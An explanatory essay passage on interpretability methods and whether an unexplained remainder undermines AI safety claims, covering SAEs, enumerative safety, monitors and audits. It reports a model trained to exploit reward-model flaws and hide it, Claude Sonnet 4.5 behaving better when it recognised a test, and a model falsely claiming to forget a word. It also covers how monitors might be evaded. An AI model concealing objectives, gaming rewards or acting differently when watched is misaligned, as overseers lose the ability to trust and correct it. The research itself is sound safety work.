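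These bit counts depend on what seemed likely beforehand. The OR gate adds 1 bit because ARC assumed that AND and OR were equally likely. If ARC had expected only one gate in eight to be an OR, noticing it would add 3 bits. Researchers have no agreed way to choose these assumptions for a trained network.

ARC has since adopted a more concrete test, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An explanation passes if it lets an algorithm estimate a model's average output at least as accurately as running the model on random inputs would in the same computing time. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An algorithm given this explanation can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring a probability that small directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. But if the explanation misses a common cause that makes all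 three conditions occur together, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, so passing this test wouldn't make the remainder understandable to people. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the approach beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method relies on random weights, and ARC is still working on trained networks.

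### The length of an SAE's description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply a similar idea to dictionaries. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits per latent value. The receiver also needs the dictionary, but only once.

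For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per value, this is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 original entries at the same precision. A one-latent-at-a-time dictionary like the one mentioned earlier, with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, would need about 1,999 bits to identify the active latent and 7 for its value. That total of 2,006 bits is more than the SAE needs, so the sparsest dictionary doesn't have the shortest description. (The paper gives the total as 13,993, apparently from multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7.)

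Description length can also show when a combined latent, like the "blue square" latent discussed earlier, is worthwhile. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of tokens. Describing them with separate latents takes 0.938 bits per token. Adding a latent for their combination raises this to 0.954 bits if the properties are independent, but lowers it to 0.685 bits if they occur together on 8% of tokens.

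The GPT-2 comparison favors the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the alternatives reconstruct exactly. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared only SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had latents for small fragments, and wider ones had latents that resembled whole digits.

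Fixing the error in this way doesn't show how many bits it would take to encode, but a rough estimate is easy to calculate. If the error were Gaussian noise spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, reducing the unexplained variance from a share a to a share b would take 384 × log₂(a/b) bits per token. Going from 7% to 1% would take about 1,080 bits, in addition to the SAE's 1,405. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits. This shortens the total description if it lowers the unexplained variance from 7% to 6%, which saves 85 bits, but not if it lowers it only to 6.5%, which saves 41. The real error is partly predictable, so a better code could encode it in fewer bits.

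### What each method guarantees

| Method | What a good result establishes | Inputs covered | Main obstacle for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Average performance survives when supposedly irrelevant activity is randomised | A sample from a chosen dataset | Someone must first state precisely what each relevant part computes |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy is at least the stated figure | Every input in a defined set | Worst-case errors grow from layer to layer |
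| Certified SAE error | The error at one layer stays within a limit | A region around one sentence | The regions don't yet link up across layers |
| Surprise accounting | The explanation saves more bits than it costs | The cases being explained | No agreed starting assumptions, and no working method for trained networks |
| Description length | One dictionary is more concise than others with the same error | The activations tested | Training many large SAEs to compare is expensive |

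Description length is the easiest of these to apply to a large model, but it is the weakest evidence about the model's behaviour, because a short code can still omit something the model uses.

Even a proof that covers every input may be too weak to show that a behaviour is absent. The 95.3% bound leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncertified, and a rare dangerous behaviour could easily occur only on those. Gross and colleagues note that their approach works for any property with a formal specification, so researchers could try to bound the dangerous behaviour directly. That would require a formal definition of something like deception and a proof that stays tight through every layer.

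## Does an unexplained remainder undermine safety claims?

An unexplained remainder seriously weakens any claim that a model lacks a dangerous property, because the property could be in the remainder. It is less of a problem for claims that a monitor detects something, that a finding explains one behaviour, or that an intervention works, because researchers can test those claims directly without understanding the rest of the model.

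| Claim | Example | How the remainder could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | "This model has no tendency to deceive people" | The tendency is in the reconstruction error, or in a component with no label or a wrong one |
| Detection | "This monitor recognises harmful requests" | The monitor reads only the reconstruction, and the error holds information it needs |
| Explanation | "The model gave this answer because it represented California" | Part of the cause runs through the error |
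| Intervention | "Suppressing this latent stops the behaviour" | The model can produce the behaviour by a route the decomposition missed |

### Listing every feature

Olah (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary tests measure average performance on chosen inputs, but "never" also covers inputs nobody has tried. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might one day help support such an absence claim, because researchers could inspect every feature and so cover all of the model's behaviour in some sense. He called the idea vague and highly speculative.

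Others call this plan "enumerative safety". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The decomposition has found every feature in the model.
2. Inspectors have examined every feature and found none that is dangerous.
3. A model without dangerous features cannot behave dangerously.
4. The model is therefore safe.

Olah himself has cast doubt on whether a complete list of features is possible. His note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses an SAE that had found about 13 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude 3 Sonnet also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion, most of them very rare. He wrote that, without a breakthrough in efficiency,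 it may be effectively impossible to extract features rarer than some level.

Templeton and colleagues, who trained that SAE, also thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model took.

The coffee-shop estimate assumes that each thing a model knows about has its own feature. Claude might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name. The full list would then be shorter, but inspecting features one by one would reveal less, because a harmful behaviour could come from a combination of harmless features. Suppose a model that screens job applicants gives points for unbroken employment and for willingness to travel. It may disadvantage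 parents even though none of its features represents parenthood. Finding such cases would require examining combinations, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the plan to list all features and check each for safety.

Inspectors would also probably find some worrying features. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and said this was unsurprising because the model was trained on many stories about betrayal. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. For example, a model needs some representation of scams to recognise them. To assess safety, inspectors need to know when such a feature is active and what it then causes, which a list of features doesn't show.

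### What a clean sample rules out

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 33,554,432 latents, too many for them to inspect exhaustively. Suppose inspectors draw 300 latents at random and find none that is dangerous. If a share p of all latents were dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the latents, or roughly 340,000, are dangerous.

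About 65% of that dictionary's latents were dead, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about 105 live ones. The upper limit on the dangerous share of live latents would then be 2.8%, or about 330,000 latents. Drawing all 300 from the live latents would lower the limit to about 117,000.

A larger sample helps, but slowly. Inspectors would have to examine 300,000 latents and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that the whole dictionary contains fewer than about 340 dangerous ones. To rule out even one with the same confidence, they would have to examine 95% of the dictionary, because a single dangerous latent is equally likely to be anywhere in it.

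These figures assume that inspectors recognise every dangerous latent they see. If they recognise only 60%, the limit from inspecting 300 latents rises from 1% to about 1.7%, or 560,000 latents. Inaccurate labels could easily make them miss that many.

The sample also provides no evidence about features the dictionary never learned. If the true number of features were 1.3 billion, a dictionary with 13 million would contain 1% of them, and even inspecting every latent perfectly would leave the other 99% unexamined.

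Olah offers a partial answer to the problem of having too many features to inspect one by one. Features often come in families, so a large set of them might be understandable in the way a large database is. For example, some language models appear to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such features for 10,000 words in 50 languages, one rule would describe all 500,000. This would leave far fewer features to inspect individually, but a dangerous feature might belong to no family or might not follow its family's rule.

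Language models could also inspect every latent, which would remove the sampling error. Olah sees a difficulty with this too, because people who rely on AI to check the safety of AI need a reason to trust the system doing the checking.

### What a failed search is worth

Auditors looking for danger would normally run a targeted search rather than sample at random. Templeton and colleagues found their safety-relevant latents mainly with targeted prompts, looking for latents that were active on texts about a concern and inactive on similar texts about something else. A targeted search that finds nothing is better evidence of absence than a random sample that finds nothing, but how much better depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find.

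Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the audit would find such an objective 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.1%. If it would find one 37% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 6.5%.

Researchers can estimate the success rate by planting a problem and asking people to find it. A team at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

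Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

The study shows that auditors can find a hidden objective without explaining most of the model. It is much weaker evidence about how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. All three teams also studied the same model, and an objective that arose naturally could be harder to find.

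The study also doesn't isolate what the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. Sam Marks, its first author, later wrote that semantic search, which looks for texts with similar meanings, was a good alternative to SAEs in this exercise. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than his team had realised.

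### Is danger more likely to be in the remainder?

The calculations so far assume that dangerous features are spread evenly, but decompositions may miss them more often than other features. One reason to think so is that SAEs tend to miss rare features, and a dangerous behaviour may depend on a situation that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

The dictionary's training data may also lack the situations that matter. The text that Templeton and colleagues used contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude. But it also contained no images, and the latents still responded sensibly to them, so a dictionary can cover kinds of input that were missing from its training data.

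Retraining could also make the remainder more dangerous than its size suggests. If developers kept retraining a model until its readable components looked harmless, they could end up favouring versions whose harmful behaviour depended on components nobody could read. This is a plausible argument against using the same tool to train a model and to check it, but it isn't evidence that any existing model has changed in this way.

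There are also reasons to expect dangerous behaviour to leave traces in the part that researchers can read. Sustained deception, for example, would probably draw on common concepts, such as what another person believes. A behaviour that affected many conversations would involve activity in many conversations, which would make that activity easier for an SAE to learn.

Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger. Researchers could test this directly by planting many dangerous and harmless properties in models and comparing how much of each ends up in the remainder.

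### Detecting a property that researchers can name

A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model, because researchers can test it on examples with known answers. If it misses none of 300 harmful requests, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar requests. The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 latents, but it is more useful here because the claim is about how often the monitor fails, not whether a single exception exists. The result holds only for requests like those tested, and people who want to evade the monitor will look for ones the test didn't cover.

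The remainder matters if the monitor uses the decomposition instead of the original activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two for recognising harmful requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from training, and harmless requests about alarming text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

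They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The results went the other way:

- An ordinary linear probe on the original activations scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.
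- A classifier using a single latent could not even fit the training prompts well.
- With about 20 latents, a classifier fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

To find out whether the SAE had lost relevant information, the researchers also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations:

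| Prompts | Original SAE | SAE with further training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Similar prompts | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered about 27 times as much for unfamiliar ones. With the original SAE, a loss of 0.048 means the classifier ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. A developer who had tested only familiar prompts would have concluded the error was irrelevant. The study looked only at harmful intent, so it doesn't show whether SAEs lose more information about dangerous properties than about harmless ones.

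The lost information explains only part of the result, since the SAE classifiers also made poor use of the information that remained. Smith and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so that the probe succeeds by combining many others. Olah describes a similar case in image models, where a probe can detect dogs in a layer with no dog detector by combining the layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. The probe is still a good monitor, but its success does not show that the layer represents dogs.

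SAEs did help the researchers discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well.

Other comparisons were mixed. According to Smith and colleagues, a study of deceptive behaviour also found that linear probes did better, while Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. The DeepMind team decided to give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs but stressed that SAEs were not useless.

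Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a decomposition is complete. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier that is limited to a few latents. He thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was one of several reasons for the change, along with other failed applications and known defects of SAEs. He still counted the large gap against SAEs, because he thought a good decomposition should have included the concepts the task needed.

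Any monitor is hard to test on rare properties. Researchers at Anthropic used a language model to search 160,000 snippets of text for several concepts, to see how often the matching latents responded. They found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to evaluate the latent for it. Examples of rare dangerous behaviour would be even harder to collect, so developers often have to write them, and the monitor may then perform better in the test than in use.

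### Explaining one behaviour

An explanation of one behaviour can hold despite a large unexplained remainder if it makes a limited claim. For example, Templeton and colleagues studied how Claude 3 Sonnet works out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed latents one at a time and measured how much less the model favoured "Sacramento". The latents with the largest effects included ones for Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers.

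This supports the claim that the California latent contributed to the answer, whatever the SAE left out, but it doesn't show that these latents are the whole mechanism. The SAE covered only one layer, so the explanation omits the steps before and after it. The researchers also called the example somewhat cherry-picked and said other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

Only three of the ten latents most active on the prompt were among the ten with the largest effect, and the California latent ranked 97th by activity. Someone who read only the most active latents would have missed the intermediate step, even though the dictionary contained it.

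Some findings need the decomposition only as a source of ideas. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAEs to look for patterns in which language model answers people prefer. It found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A researcher can then label the answers for toxicity and check the preferences directly, without the SAE, which will reveal whether the latent was unreliable.

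The unexplained remainder may contain other patterns, so the study can't show that it found them all, but this doesn't make a confirmed pattern false. When a latent is used as a detector, however, its errors directly affect the result.

### Changing the model's behaviour

Researchers can test an intervention by making it and observing what the model does. In one of Templeton and colleagues' examples, a user told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model claimed it had, although it can't delete a word from the conversation. When the researchers increased a latent for openness and honesty, the model answered accurately. The intervention worked in that conversation even though nobody could explain most of the model.

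Stronger claims about interventions depend more on the remainder. If a developer says that suppressing a latent prevents a behaviour, the claim is true only if the behaviour can't arise in some other way. Marks describes a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. His team identified and removed the latents related to gender, without needing data that separated gender from profession. Information about gender could have remained in the error or in other latents, so the team could only tell whether the removal had worked by testing the classifier afterwards. Marks notes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which makes the task weaker evidence for the method.

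AI companies have begun to use interventions like these in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used Anthropic's work on this problem as an example of simple steering working better than complex methods.

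This kind of experiment can show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model would behave well if it didn't recognise the test at all, because researchers can suppress only the representations they have found. They could check for others by training a new probe after the intervention and seeing whether it can still distinguish tests from ordinary use.

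No common standard appears to require system cards or risk reports to state how much activity the researchers' tools left unexplained. That figure may matter little for a claim based on an intervention. But if a report says that an internal inspection found no sign of a dangerous property, readers need more than the counts that any study of components should give. They also need to know which layers the inspection covered and how often the same procedure finds a property that researchers have planted.

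### How complete does an account need to be?

Defenders of complete reverse engineering argue that partial methods can mislead. Olah thinks researchers who start from a plausible idea about a network will often find evidence for it even when it is wrong, as with the dog detector. An account built from small, thoroughly checked parts would give them something to test such ideas against. In 2024, he was optimistic that researchers could work on the remaining obstacles in parallel.

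Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that developers can currently find a new way around a model's safeguards only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, he argues, they might be able to block all such methods systematically and describe what dangerous knowledge the model has. But blocking all of them requires confidence that none is left in the unexplained remainder, so these benefits depend on nearly complete coverage.

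Nanda once shared this ambition but no longer does. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He still considers a partial picture useful alongside other safeguards. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team describes moving from ambitious reverse engineering to concrete safety problems where it can measure progress.

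On this view, an internal monitor is one safeguard among several and can be valuable despite a large remainder. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous cases and an internal monitor misses 20%. If their failures are independent, only 2% of dangerous cases escape both. If the monitor misses every case that the tests miss, 10% still escape both. The size of the remainder therefore matters less than whether the monitor catches cases that the other safeguards miss.

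Marks also doubts that a complete, detailed account would be much more valuable than an approximate one. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where data can't distinguish a good process from a bad one, such as a model saying what it thinks is correct from a model saying what it thinks the listener believes. Another participant in the discussion questions whether such cases would arise often, since developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

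These positions concern different standards of safety, so they conflict less than they seem to. A monitor that catches some problems can reduce risk, but a developer who promises that a model will never do something must also account for the remainder, and proved bounds are not yet informative for whole models of that size. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The risk is greatest when a developer tests a model by the weaker standard and then describes the result as a guarantee.
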